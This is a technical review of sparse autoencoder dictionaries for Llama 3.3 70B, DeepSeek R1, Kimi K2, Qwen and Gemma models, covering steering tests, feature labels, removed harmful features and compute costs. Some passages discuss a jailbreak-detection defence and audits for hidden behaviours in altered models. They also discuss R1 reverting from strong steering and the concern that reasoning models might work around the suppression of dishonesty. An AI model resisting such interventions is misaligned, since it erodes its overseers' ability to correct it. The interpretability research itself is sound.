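To judge steering, Goodfire had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score steered responses to greetings, creative writing tasks and factual questions. The target behaviours included anxiety, melancholy and talking like a pirate. In a worked example for the December post, Goodfire asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while raising the value of a single pirate feature. Claude then rated each response from 0 to 100 on how coherent it was and how much it sounded like a pirate.

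At a strength of 0.4, a few elements of pirate speech appeared. At around 0.5, the whole response switched to pirate style, and Claude's rating rose sharply. At 0.6, most of the facts were still right, but the size of the galaxy was wrong. At 1, many facts were wrong, and the model gave quantities on a far more everyday scale, in nautical units such as knots. At 1.4, every factual claim was false, but the response still got a high rating.

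The high rating reflects a fault in the evaluation, since Goodfire had asked Claude about coherence and style but not accuracy. Goodfire suggests adding a separate fact check and warns that model-written evaluations may have other undiscovered blind spots. Goodfire does not know how steering damages Llama's recall of facts.

In this example the feature's effect matches its label, but the model talks like a pirate and still gets most of the astronomy right only within a narrow range of strengths. One feature and one question cannot show how common this problem is, but an independent test on school and professional exam questions gives a better idea.

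### Auto Steer against a prompt

Finding a suitable feature and strength by hand is slow, so Goodfire's API had a function, Auto Steer, to automate it. Given a short description of a behaviour, Auto Steer generated examples with and without it, looked for features that distinguished the two sets, and chose a value for each. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) compared Auto Steer with adding the description to the prompt. They used 14 behaviours, such as being funny, concise or misleading, and 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, three from each of its 57 subjects. The model had to write out its reasoning before answering, and GPT-4o-mini scored the reasoning for coherence and for the requested behaviour. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B, with both scores out of 5.

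| | No instruction | Prompt | Auto Steer | Prompt and Auto Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| Correct answers | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Auto Steer produced more of the requested behaviour than the prompt did, but the model's accuracy on questions was 13.5 percentage points lower. The drop varied a lot between behaviours, and steering towards a motivational style reduced accuracy to 36%. On Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy fell further, from 66% with a prompt to 46% with Auto Steer. These figures are more trustworthy than the pirate ratings because they don't depend on a judging model. However, Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked a properly marked answer, so some of the drop may come from garbled formatting rather than lost knowledge.

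Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best overall balance, which is true of the options they tested. But on Llama 3.3 70B the prompt raised the behaviour score by only 0.02, and a prompt with so little effect would be expected to do little harm. A fairer test would compare accuracy after adjusting the steering strength and the wording of the prompt so that both methods produced the same amount of the behaviour. They used only Auto Steer's default strength, and note that a lower one might preserve more of the model's ability. The study is therefore strong evidence against the default settings, but weaker evidence against steering with this dictionary in general.

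### Steering and classification favour different dictionaries

Besides steering, features can be used as classifiers that detect whether a concept is present in a text. In Goodfire's experience, steering works best with a narrow, sparse dictionary near the middle of the model, while classification probably benefits from a wider one in an early or late layer, depending on the task. Goodfire published no measurements to support this.

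A plausible reason, though, is that as a dictionary grows, broad features tend to give way to more specific ones, like Llama Scope's feature for Brexit. Someone who wants the model to talk like a pirate would prefer one feature for the whole style to 20 features for different nautical phrases. Detecting mentions of Brexit, however, requires the specific feature.

Goodfire suggests combining two newer designs, crosscoders and Matryoshka dictionaries. A crosscoder learns features from all layers together, which removes the need to choose a layer. A Matryoshka dictionary nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one, so it can keep broad features alongside specific ones.

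Some applications combine detection and steering. In its launch post for the API, Goodfire described a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. When the system detects features typical of a jailbreak, it strengthens the model's refusal feature. Goodfire reported that this made the model much more resistant to jailbreaks without reducing its performance. This is compatible with the losses that Sprejer and colleagues measured, because the system steers only when it detects a jailbreak, so ordinary users would be affected only by false alarms.

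The 70B dictionary is small and covers a single layer, so it is closer to what Goodfire recommends for steering. Safety studies often use it for detection instead, and a wider dictionary might have done better at that task.

### Are 121 active features too few?

Goodfire's preference for sparse dictionaries conflicts with a later paper, *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which argues that a dictionary whose L0 is too low learns the wrong features, because mixing concepts together lowers its reconstruction error.

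A simplified version of an example from their proof shows why. Suppose concept A appears alone on 40% of tokens, A and B appear together on another 40%, and neither appears on the rest. Both concepts have strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. The dictionary can use only one feature per token.

- If its feature for A is correct, it reconstructs A perfectly when A is alone. When both are present it misses B, for a squared error of 1. The average error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.
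- If the feature points halfway between A and B, it reconstructs the two together perfectly. When A is alone, it turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), for a squared error of 0.5. The average error is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

Training therefore favours the mixture, even though the mixture matches neither concept. Concepts that tend not to occur together also mix, but with a negative sign, so a feature for French poetry might include a small negative component for Harry Potter.

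Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also made artificial activations from 50 known concepts, with an average of 11 present in each. A dictionary trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, although all its features were mixtures of concepts. A dictionary of the true concepts, held to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Choosing the dictionary that reconstructs best at a given L0, which is the usual practice, would therefore mean rejecting the correct one. Setting L0 too high also caused mixing, but left many features intact.

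Nobody knows the true concepts in a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested how well a few features from a dictionary could predict properties of a text. They trained dictionaries with a range of L0 values on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and ran the test on more than 100 tasks. Performance peaked at an L0 of about 200. Most of the public dictionaries they looked up had an L0 below 100.

Goodfire's L0 of 121 is above that of most public dictionaries but well below 200. It is unclear whether this is too low, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test this dictionary or any model near its size. A larger model may represent more concepts per token, which would raise the ideal L0. But they also found that dictionaries with too few features for all the concepts do best with a lower L0, and this one is small for its model. Their diagnostic compares the average similarity between feature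 directions across dictionaries with different L0 values, so applying it would mean training several new dictionaries for layer 50.

They also suspect that mixed features explain some of the disappointing results of steering, because strengthening a mixture pushes the model towards combinations of concepts that never occur in normal text. If so, sparser dictionaries should steer worse, which is the opposite of what Goodfire reports. Neither side has published a direct test. It would be fairly simple to train dictionaries for the same layer that differ only in L0, then measure both the target behaviour and factual accuracy as the steering strength rises.

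### Features that Goodfire removed

Before publishing its dictionaries, Goodfire removed features it considered harmful. Harmful and dead features together made up about 3.5% of the dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B and 30% of the one for Llama 3.1 8B, but Goodfire does not say how many were dead. McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* says the company targeted features for harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviours. Most of the harmful features related to graphic descriptions of crimes, which occur in the chat data. Safety researchers can ask Goodfire for access to the removed features.

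For the 70B model, 3.5% is about 2,300 features. Goodfire probably blanked them out rather than deleting them, since the published file is 4.3 GB and would be about 4.1 GB without them. If so, they would look like ordinary dead features in that file.

Goodfire filtered some features out of the dictionary, which matters for audits that use it to look for hidden behaviours in altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B. If a researcher searches for a feature about making explosives and finds none, the model may still represent the concept. Goodfire may have removed the feature, the dictionary may have been too small to learn it, or the feature may be there under a misleading label. Any dictionary has gaps, but some of the gaps in this one are in topics that safety researchers care about. The filter left other relevant features in place, including those labelled as deception.

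Finding a feature is more informative than failing to find one. If a feature activates reliably on texts about explosives and on little else, the model represents at layer 50 that a text is about explosives, regardless of which other features Goodfire removed.

Removing features also limits steering experiments. Whatever the removed features helped to reconstruct is now in the error term, which steering does not change. If a researcher suppresses every visible feature for a harmful topic and the model still writes about it, the removed features are one possible reason. The filter may also have missed some features. In its Llama-3-8B dictionary, Goodfire often found several features that activated on similar inputs, and blocking a behaviour frequently required suppressing more than one.

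Researchers who need to know whether the model represents a specific harmful concept can avoid the problem by training a simple classifier on the activations instead of using a dictionary.

### Labels, old and new

The downloadable file contains weights but no labels. Researchers could read the labels only through Goodfire's hosted service, which the company has since retired. Those who collected the labels before then found them for 61,521 of the 65,536 features, so about 4,000 (6%) are missing. Jiang and colleagues suggest that harmful features were removed, but these make up only 3.5% of all features, which explains a little over half of the missing labels.

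The original labels are also of mixed quality. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, tested them by having a language model write texts to match each label and checking whether the feature activated. Goodfire's labels for the 70B dictionary scored about 50%. A broad label can be accurate but still score poorly if the generated texts miss the particular case the feature responds to, so this score does not mean that half the labels are wrong.

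Pepper and colleagues also found a way to write better labels. They inserted a feature's direction into a prompt in place of a word and asked Llama what the word meant. The raw direction rarely works, so they first adjusted it with a small set of learned numbers, which in the simplest version rescale the direction and add a fixed vector. They trained the adjustment on Goodfire's own labels, and the new labels scored 70%. The method had some advantage because it generated six candidate labels per feature and picked the best. Pepper and colleagues tested the effect of this on the 8B model by adding five paraphrases of each Goodfire label. The score for Goodfire's labels rose from 51% to 56%, compared with 59% for the new method, so most of the gap on that model came from having more candidates.

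In November 2025, the feature-browsing site Neuronpedia took over part of the hosting. Its announcement, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, described pages with new automatic labels for the dictionary's features and a way to run the model and see which features activate. Neuronpedia added steering on 22 November. A single request could hold up to four prompts of 256 tokens each, enough for short questions but not for long conversations.

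Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the new labels, and some are much better than others. The label "release of versions and dates" fits feature 34001, which makes the model more likely to produce tokens such as "Notes" and "date". Feature 45033 has the label "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres", a list of unrelated words in several languages that gives no idea of what the feature does. Feature 978 has no label and no known activations. It could be dead, removed by Goodfire, or rare. Neuronpedia may have missed a rare feature because it searched only 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens, about 1.3 million tokens in total, compared with 10 million in EleutherAI's pipeline.

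As a result, papers from different years may use different labels for the same feature of Llama 3.3 70B. A study may be hard to repeat if it identifies a feature only by its label and doesn't give the feature's number.

### Using the dictionary to read other models' text

Jiang and colleagues use the dictionary in a way that is less sensitive to these problems. They use Llama 3.3 70B to analyze other texts rather than studying the model itself. They run a text from any source, such as another model's response, through Llama and record each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. This turns the text into a list of 65,536 numbers, most of them zero, and researchers can compare thousands of texts by counting which features appear in each.

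One application is finding how two sets of texts differ. The researchers gave the same 1,000 chat prompts to several models and looked for features that were more common in one model's responses. A language model turned the results into hypotheses, and another checked each hypothesis against the responses. One finding was that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. Asking a language model to compare the responses directly found smaller differences and cost two to eight times as much.

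The dictionary can also find texts that have a property instead of texts that mention it. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", a conventional search method returned a text about repetitive loops, while the dictionary returned a text that kept repeating itself, because the dictionary has a feature with almost exactly that label. The search worked best on chat responses and similar material, as expected from the training data.

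The labels were still a problem, so Jiang and colleagues wrote new ones for the 200 most relevant features when comparing models. A bad label does limited damage here, though, because the researchers check every hypothesis against the actual texts. If the dictionary lacks a feature, they may overlook a difference, but this leads to a false conclusion only if they claim to have found every difference.

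Jiang and colleagues used the dictionary to study a sample of the training data for Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI made by further training Llama 3.1 8B. They found that features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with features for "hope" in the responses, because a set of maths answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then tested Tülu 3 on new prompts and found that it had learned the phrase, especially for problems with several parts and a named character. It even used the phrase in answer to some programming questions of that form. Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B never did. The habit is harmless but unintended, and a simpler method, in which a language model searched the same data for correlations, had missed the pattern.

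## Goodfire's dictionaries for DeepSeek R1

In April 2025 Goodfire released two dictionaries for the original DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, almost ten times as many as Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire's announcement, *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, describes them as the first public sparse autoencoders for a true reasoning model and for any model of this size. The earlier EleutherAI and OpenMOSS dictionaries were for much smaller models distilled from R1.

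Goodfire also reported two steering effects in R1 that it had not seen in other models. Steering failed at the start of R1's reasoning and worked only after the model had written a stock opening phrase. When Goodfire steered too strongly, R1 went back to its original behaviour before its output broke down.

### How R1 produces an answer

R1 writes a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens, and then an answer, with a pair of markers separating the two. The same network produces both, one token at a time. Each token depends on all the text before it, so the answer can build on the reasoning. Researchers can record and steer R1's activations during the chain of thought just as they can during the answer.

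DeepSeek made R1 from its general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepSeek first trained V3 on a few thousand long examples of reasoning to teach it the format and prevent problems such as repetitive loops. It then used reinforcement learning, which had the model attempt many problems and made the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. R1 therefore learned largely from reasoning it had generated itself.

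R1 is also a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the whole feedforward block of each layer. In most of its layers, R1 replaces this block with many smaller networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that 37 billion parameters, or about 5.5% of the total, are active for any one token. Using only a few experts per token saves computation but little memory, because the next token may need different ones. The experts' outputs all go into a single residual stream, so a sparse autoencoder can work on R1 in the same way as on Llama.

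### Width and training data

Both dictionaries are for layer 37 of R1's 61, about as far through the model as layer 50 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire trained one on its own reasoning dataset, which it also released, and the other on OpenR1-Math, a large public dataset of mathematical reasoning.

The configuration file on Goodfire's download page, *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, lists an input width of 7,168 for the mathematics dictionary, the same as R1's residual stream, and an expansion factor of 4, so the dictionary has 28,672 features. The file also sets $k$ to 128, which suggests a TopK design with 128 active features per token.

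| | Llama 3.3 70B | R1, mathematics | R1, general reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 65,536 | 28,672 | at least 24,000 |
| Expansion factor | 8 | 4 | unknown |
| Active per token | 121 | 128 | unknown |
| Training data | chats | OpenR1-Math | Goodfire's reasoning dataset |

The minimum for the general dictionary comes from the highest feature number among Goodfire's examples, 24186. It may well have 28,672 features too.

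The mathematics dictionary has 28,672 features, less than half as many as Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, although R1 is a much larger model. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1,170 times as many features as the mathematics dictionary. Training on a single subject partly makes up for the small size, because the dictionary doesn't need features for unrelated subjects. But it probably still has too few to separate most of the specific concepts that R1 uses even within mathematics.

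Goodfire found many features for behaviours typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking, where the model abandons one approach and tries another. It presented five hand-picked features from the general dictionary and an interactive map of the rest. Like the features that Ma and colleagues tested in the distilled Llama, a feature that activates when R1 backtracks might only be responding to words such as "wait". Testing this would require inserting such words into ordinary text and running it through R1.

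### Databases for people who cannot run R1

Few outsiders can run that test, because it requires running R1 to produce the activations that the mathematics dictionary takes as input. R1's parameters take up 671 gigabytes even at one byte each, while eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each hold only 640. The dictionary itself is much smaller. Its encoder and decoder have about 411 million weights in total, or 1.6 gigabytes at 4 bytes each, and Goodfire provides sample code that loads it on a CPU.

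Paying someone else to run the model is also expensive. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a broad study of R1's behaviour, cites the cost of querying the model as one reason its experiments were only initial investigations. That study needed only R1's text, while dictionary research also needs the model's activations, which ordinary commercial access doesn't provide.

Goodfire therefore published databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly. Anyone can use them to judge whether a feature's top examples have something in common, or to have a language model write a new label for the feature.

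The databases are less useful for testing whether a label is accurate, because they leave out weaker activations and texts that don't activate the feature. They also can't be used for steering, so Goodfire's two steering findings are the hardest part of the release for outsiders to check.

According to the model card, Goodfire first uploaded an incorrect version of "the logic SAE" and replaced it on 17 April. The release contains only two dictionaries, so that name presumably refers to the general one. Feature numbers from the faulty file probably don't match those in the corrected one, and anyone using an early copy will need to download the corrected file.

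### Steering fails until the opening is over

Goodfire usually starts steering at the first token of a model's response. In R1, that is the first token of the chain of thought, and steering from there failed. Steering worked when Goodfire waited until R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…".

This is odd, because steering that starts at the first token would normally continue for the rest of the response. The two methods would then differ only in whether they also steer the opening. Unless Goodfire's early attempts steered only the opening, steering those first few words must somehow stop the later steering from working, rather than just having no effect on the opening itself.

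Goodfire's worked example uses the question "What is 1024 times 2?" and feature 22286, labelled "Division". If steering works, the model should divide and get 512 instead of 2,048. Steering succeeded at strengths 5, 6 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, whose units Goodfire doesn't define. This is good evidence that the feature affects the output as expected from its label, because the change is specific and easy to check. But the example varies the strength of steering, not when it starts, so it doesn't show how often starting early fails.

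Goodfire's explanation is that R1 effectively treats the opening as part of the prompt, because such phrases were so common in the reasoning it was trained on. Three further observations fit this:

- More than 95% of R1's English chains of thought begin with "Okay,".
- Attention sinks appear towards the end of the opening. Goodfire uses this term for tokens whose average activation strength is far higher than normal, and it usually sees them at the very start of a response.
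- The mix of active features changes sharply between the prompt with the opening, the rest of the chain of thought, and the final answer.

The attention sinks and the change in features are evidence, separate from the steering result, for the idea that R1's internal boundary comes after the opening. But they don't show that the boundary exists because the phrase was common in training. The 95% figure describes only the first word of R1's output. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* notes that DeepSeek has disclosed little about R1's exact training data, so outsiders can't count the phrases in it.

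The content of the opening could matter more than its familiarity. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) examined 100 of R1's chains of thought and found that they typically begin with an "initialization" phase, in which the model rephrases the task. The opening may resemble a prompt internally because it repeats what the prompt asked.

A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by writing the first sentence of R1's chain of thought, restating the question in words R1 would almost never use, and steering from the first token. Steering should work immediately if familiarity is what matters, but should still fail until the sentence ends if the restated question is what matters.

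Whatever the cause, someone who steers R1 from the first token, as is usual with other models, could easily conclude, wrongly, that its features don't control its behaviour.

### Too much steering brings back the original behaviour

In Anthropic's and Goodfire's earlier experiments, the effect of steering grew with its strength until the text stopped making sense. With some of R1's features, the steered behaviour appeared and then disappeared as the strength increased, before the output became incoherent.

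Goodfire demonstrated this on the question "What is the meaning of life?" using feature 15072, labelled "Answer Quickly", which shortens the time R1 spends thinking. Of the whole-number strengths from 1 to 10, only 5, 6 and 7 worked. The range is the same as for the division feature, but that may be a coincidence or a result of how Goodfire chose its examples.

A simple picture of steering doesn't predict this. R1's layers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before reading it. Suppose the stream has length 1 and steering adds $\alpha$ times a feature direction at right angles to it. After rescaling, the feature's component and the length of everything else are

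$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}$$

As $\alpha$ rises from 0.5 to 2, the feature's component grows from 0.45 to 0.89, and the rest shrinks from 0.89 to 0.45. This fits the usual pattern, in which the feature displaces the information the model needs to write coherently. But this change in proportions doesn't explain why the feature's effect vanishes while the text is still coherent, so something in the later layers must respond differently to very strong steering.

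Goodfire's working hypothesis is that R1 implicitly recognises that its activations are in a confused state, then stops and corrects course. Its researchers think that training a model to reason may encourage this, since reasoning models often abandon an approach that isn't working. They offer no direct evidence that R1 recognises its confused state. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, also sometimes recovers from steering, mostly at intermediate strengths.

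A less striking explanation is that later layers respond to "Answer Quickly" only within a certain range. At 8, the feature may be so far outside its normal values that those layers no longer respond to it, although the rest of the computation still works. The chain of thought could help distinguish the two explanations. If the model is correcting itself, it might start to answer quickly and then resume thinking, whereas if it no longer responds to the feature, it would think at length from the start.

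A better test would keep the feature at 6, where it works, and add a large random direction to the activations. If R1 reacts to disturbance in general, the random direction should also bring back the original behaviour. If the problem is an extreme value of this one feature, the random direction should have less effect.

R1's mixture-of-experts design is another possible cause. Its routers choose experts based on the residual stream, so strong steering at layer 37 could change which experts the later layers use. The Llama models Goodfire had steered before have no experts, so R1 differs from them in both training and design, and Goodfire's comparison can't separate their effects. DeepSeek-V3 would be a natural control, because it has the same design as R1 without the reasoning training. If steering V3 produces the same reversal, the reasoning training can't be the whole explanation.

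The reversal makes it harder to tell when R1 is being steered too strongly. Most models produce nonsense when the strength is too high, but normal-looking text from R1 could mean that the strength is too low or too high. A researcher who tried "Answer Quickly" only at strengths 2, 4, 8 and 10 would conclude that it does nothing. Goodfire raises a more serious concern that, if reasoning models in general can work around such changes, suppressing behaviors such as dishonest responses may require more sophisticated methods.

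Goodfire reported the reversal for "some features", without a count, and wrote that it hadn't yet systematically investigated how often the two effects occur or what causes them. "Answer Quickly" would be a good feature to test first because chain-of-thought length is easy to measure. Running a few hundred questions at each strength, with a random direction of equal size for comparison, would show how reliable the reversal is for that feature.

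### Later use

No published independent study seems to have used the R1 dictionaries, and Hugging Face doesn't track their downloads, so it is hard to tell how many people have tried them. Later research on R1-style reasoning has tended to use the distilled models, as Ma and colleagues did. These need far less compute to run, but they lack R1's mixture-of-experts architecture and were trained on its outputs instead of through its reinforcement learning, so studying them can't establish what happens in R1 itself.

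Goodfire has since steered another very large reasoning model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in the middle of its chain of thought. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* mentions neither a delayed start nor a return to the original behaviour. This is only weak evidence that neither occurred, because the post is about collecting activations and doesn't explain how the steering worked.

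## Kimi K2 Thinking and the cost of a trillion-parameter dictionary

Kimi K2 Thinking is an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has about a trillion parameters, roughly one and a half times as many as R1. On 25 February 2026, Goodfire published an account of how it collected enough activations from the model to train a sparse autoencoder. The account is useful mainly as a guide to costs, because Goodfire does not appear to have released the autoencoder.

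Goodfire collected activations for 3 billion tokens in what it called an initial pass. It thinks tens of millions of tokens are enough for a useful dictionary on a small model, but that large models need more because they encode more concepts and finer distinctions. OpenAI had used 40 billion tokens to train its GPT-4 autoencoder.

### Collecting 3 billion activations overnight

Goodfire ran the model on servers with eight GPUs each, using a modified version of SGLang, an open-source program for running large models quickly. The process had five steps:

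1. Goodfire prepared all the text in advance, so the model didn't have to write anything while Goodfire recorded its activations.
2. The model read the text as a prompt. It can process many tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it has to write a response one token at a time, which is much slower. The activations are essentially the same either way, because each token's activations depend only on the text up to that point.
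3. Goodfire read the residual stream just after the eight GPUs had synchronised. Each GPU holds a slice of a layer's weights and computes part of the result. Once they have combined their parts, each holds the complete vector, so nobody has to assemble it from eight pieces.
4. The GPU copied the vector to a reserved area of its own memory and went on with the next computation. In the background, one process moved the copy to the server's main memory, and another compressed it and wrote it to disk.
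5. The writing process matched each vector to its token. To keep the GPUs busy, SGLang joins unrelated texts into one batch and cuts long texts into chunks. Goodfire therefore stored a small record with each batch, from which the program worked out the text and position each vector came from.

One server processed 14,000 tokens per second, so it would need about 60 hours to process 3 billion tokens. Ten servers took about six hours, or 480 GPU-hours in total. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that is around $1,400, not counting the cost of preparing the text.

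For comparison, Goodfire mentions a speed of 100 tokens per second, at which the job would take about 347 days, which Goodfire rounds up to "over a year". This comparison exaggerates the benefit of the new system, because part of the difference comes from using ten servers. Goodfire also estimates that a simpler method on the same hardware would take about a week, which makes its system nearly 30 times faster than that method.

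The compressed activations take up about 33 terabytes, or 11,000 bytes per token. An uncompressed vector takes about 14,300 bytes, because Kimi K2's residual stream has 7,168 dimensions, like R1's, and each number takes 2 bytes. Each server had to write only about 150 megabytes per second, which an ordinary solid-state drive can handle. It was harder to save the data without stalling the GPUs.

All of this is for a single layer. Storing activations from all 61 layers would take about 2,000 terabytes, so anyone who wanted dictionaries for every layer, like Llama Scope's, would probably have to train them without storing the activations, as EleutherAI does.

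### Steering Kimi K2 into slang

Goodfire's Mark Bissell demonstrated the dictionary in a February 2026 podcast interview, Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. Bissell asked Kimi K2 to look for a bug in SGLang's code and, while the model was working, amplified feature 43205, which makes it write in Gen Z slang. After a short delay, the slang appeared in both the chain of thought and the output, and the model could still use its tools. Bissell also mentioned features for concision and for the choice of programming language, and described the demo as hacky and fragile.

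The working tool calls are some evidence that steering left the model's abilities intact, but Goodfire did not report measuring whether it still found bugs as well as before. A loss of accuracy like the 13 points Llama 3.3 70B lost under Auto Steer would be easy to miss in a demo like this. The demo also could not show whether Kimi K2 shares R1's resistance to early steering, because steering began well after the model's opening words.

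Goodfire emphasises that steering changed the model's reasoning, whereas prompts generally change only the output. It doesn't report trying the obvious alternative of asking Kimi K2 to reason in slang.

If the numbering starts at zero, feature 43205 means the dictionary has at least 43,206 features, about six per dimension. A dictionary this size has about 620 million weights. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so one pass through 3 billion tokens needs about $1.1 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or around ten hours on one GPU that sustains $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. Running Kimi K2 therefore probably took far more compute than training the dictionary.

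### No weights or error measures

Goodfire's account doesn't give the layer, the number of features, the L0 or the reconstruction error. In September 2026, Goodfire's public list on Hugging Face had six models, including the dictionaries for R1 and Llama 3.3 70B but none for Kimi K2. The most recently updated was an August 2025 dictionary for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. In late November 2026, Neuronpedia's list of releases didn't include a Kimi K2 dictionary either.

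Outsiders are therefore in much the same position as with Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, except that Kimi K2 is open, so another group could train its own dictionary. By the estimates above, a well-funded university group could afford the computing, but the engineering may be harder to reproduce.

### Dictionaries from developers and individuals

Some of the largest recent collections come from the companies that make the models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes 544 dictionaries that Alibaba's Qwen team released for seven of its own models. Each layer of each model has two, which differ in L0 and sometimes also in width. The largest of the seven models are Qwen3.5-27B and a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters.

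Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 covers the Gemma 3 family, up to 27 billion parameters. According to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries for the attention and feedforward blocks as well as transcoders, while Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream.

Neither collection is independent in the sense used here, because each developer studied its own models. Developers do have the advantage of access to their models' original training data. The Qwen team sampled text from its in-house pretraining data, and Google's training data is also proprietary. Outsiders can't repeat either training run exactly, so *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* instead uses a public web dataset to train dictionaries for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models.

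Another obstacle is that the Qwen team left out extremely large activations, which occur mostly at the first token of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the team didn't specify the cut-off. Anyone who measures the reconstruction error therefore has to guess which tokens to exclude, and a few huge activations can greatly affect the result.

The Qwen team uses its features to improve models as well as to study them. In one example, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team found a highly active feature for Chinese, and suppressing it removed the Chinese text. The team then added a penalty on such features during training to discourage unwanted language switching. It also strengthened features for repetition to make a model produce endlessly repetitive responses, which are normally rare, and used these as negative examples in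 reinforcement learning. If the training works, the model no longer needs steering during use, which avoids steering's usual side effects.

Individual researchers have also trained dictionaries for fairly large models. Neuronpedia hosts one by Bartosz Cywinski for Olmo 3 32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and others by Andy Arditi for gpt-oss-20b. David Chanin, who co-wrote the paper on dictionaries with too few active features, has contributed dictionaries for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models. None of these dictionaries appears to be for a model with more than about 35 billion parameters, half as many as Llama 3.3 70B.

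### The same task with two different dictionaries

Comparing models by their features is difficult, as a November 2026 study by Haldar, Cho and colleagues shows. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, they had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B grade 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They used Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope to record which features were active just before each model gave its grade. They then looked for features that were active disproportionately often on summaries that human experts had rated highly, or on those rated poorly. The table shows the results at layer 53, near the end of both models. Ranges cover the four criteria.

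| | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 16,384 | 81,920 |
| Active features per prompt | 43–46 | 100 |
| Features active on at least one summary | 132–152 | 182–213 |
| Share of these active on almost every summary | 9–11% | 30–38% |
| Features related to quality | 42–87 | 44–75 |

Qwen-Scope's dictionaries use TopK, which selects a fixed number of features, while Gemma Scope 2 gives each feature a threshold, so the number of active features can vary. Some of the Qwen features that are active on almost every summary may be active only because TopK has to select 100.

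When Haldar and colleagues picked features for two different criteria from separate halves of the data, the sets overlapped by 62% on average in Gemma and 40% in Qwen. The lower overlap might mean that Qwen distinguishes the four criteria more clearly, or it might result from differences in the dictionaries' width and sparsity. Haldar and colleagues warn against comparing the two models' features directly because of these differences. A fair comparison would require training dictionaries of the same design on both models, ideally with the same text.

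Comparisons within a model are safer. In seven of eight cases, simple classifiers that used only the quality-related features agreed with the experts better than the models' own grades did. They also beat classifiers trained on the raw activations in seven of eight cases, mostly by small margins. Neuronpedia's labels for the Gemma features were about numbers and code, not summary quality, so features can be useful for prediction even when their labels don't show why they help.

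The study took 314 GPU-hours, including failed runs, on servers with four A100s each, which is less than Goodfire used to collect activations from Kimi K2. The study was possible because both the models and the dictionaries were available to download.

### Straight directions and curved concepts

In 2026 Goodfire also began writing about a more basic limit of sparse autoencoders. Each feature is a straight direction, but many concepts seem to lie on curves or curved surfaces in activation space. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, published on 21 May, uses temperature as an example. In Llama 3.1 8B, a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" responds at one end of the temperature curve, and a feature for extreme heat responds at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but neither feature shows that the model represents temperature as a continuous scale.

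The research paper behind the post gives more detail. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent a curved concept:

- In compact capture, a small group of features is active for every value of the concept, and their strengths work like coordinates.
- In shattering, each feature covers its own short stretch of the curve.
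- In dilution, many features cover overlapping stretches, with no small group that accounts for the whole curve.

Tests of five sparse autoencoder designs, all trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, found dilution. As features were added one at a time, starting with the most useful, the reconstruction of each concept's curve kept improving well beyond the number of features that compact capture would need. When the concept was calendar years, most of the dictionaries had some features for the last digit, which were active on every tenth year, and others with information about the decade.

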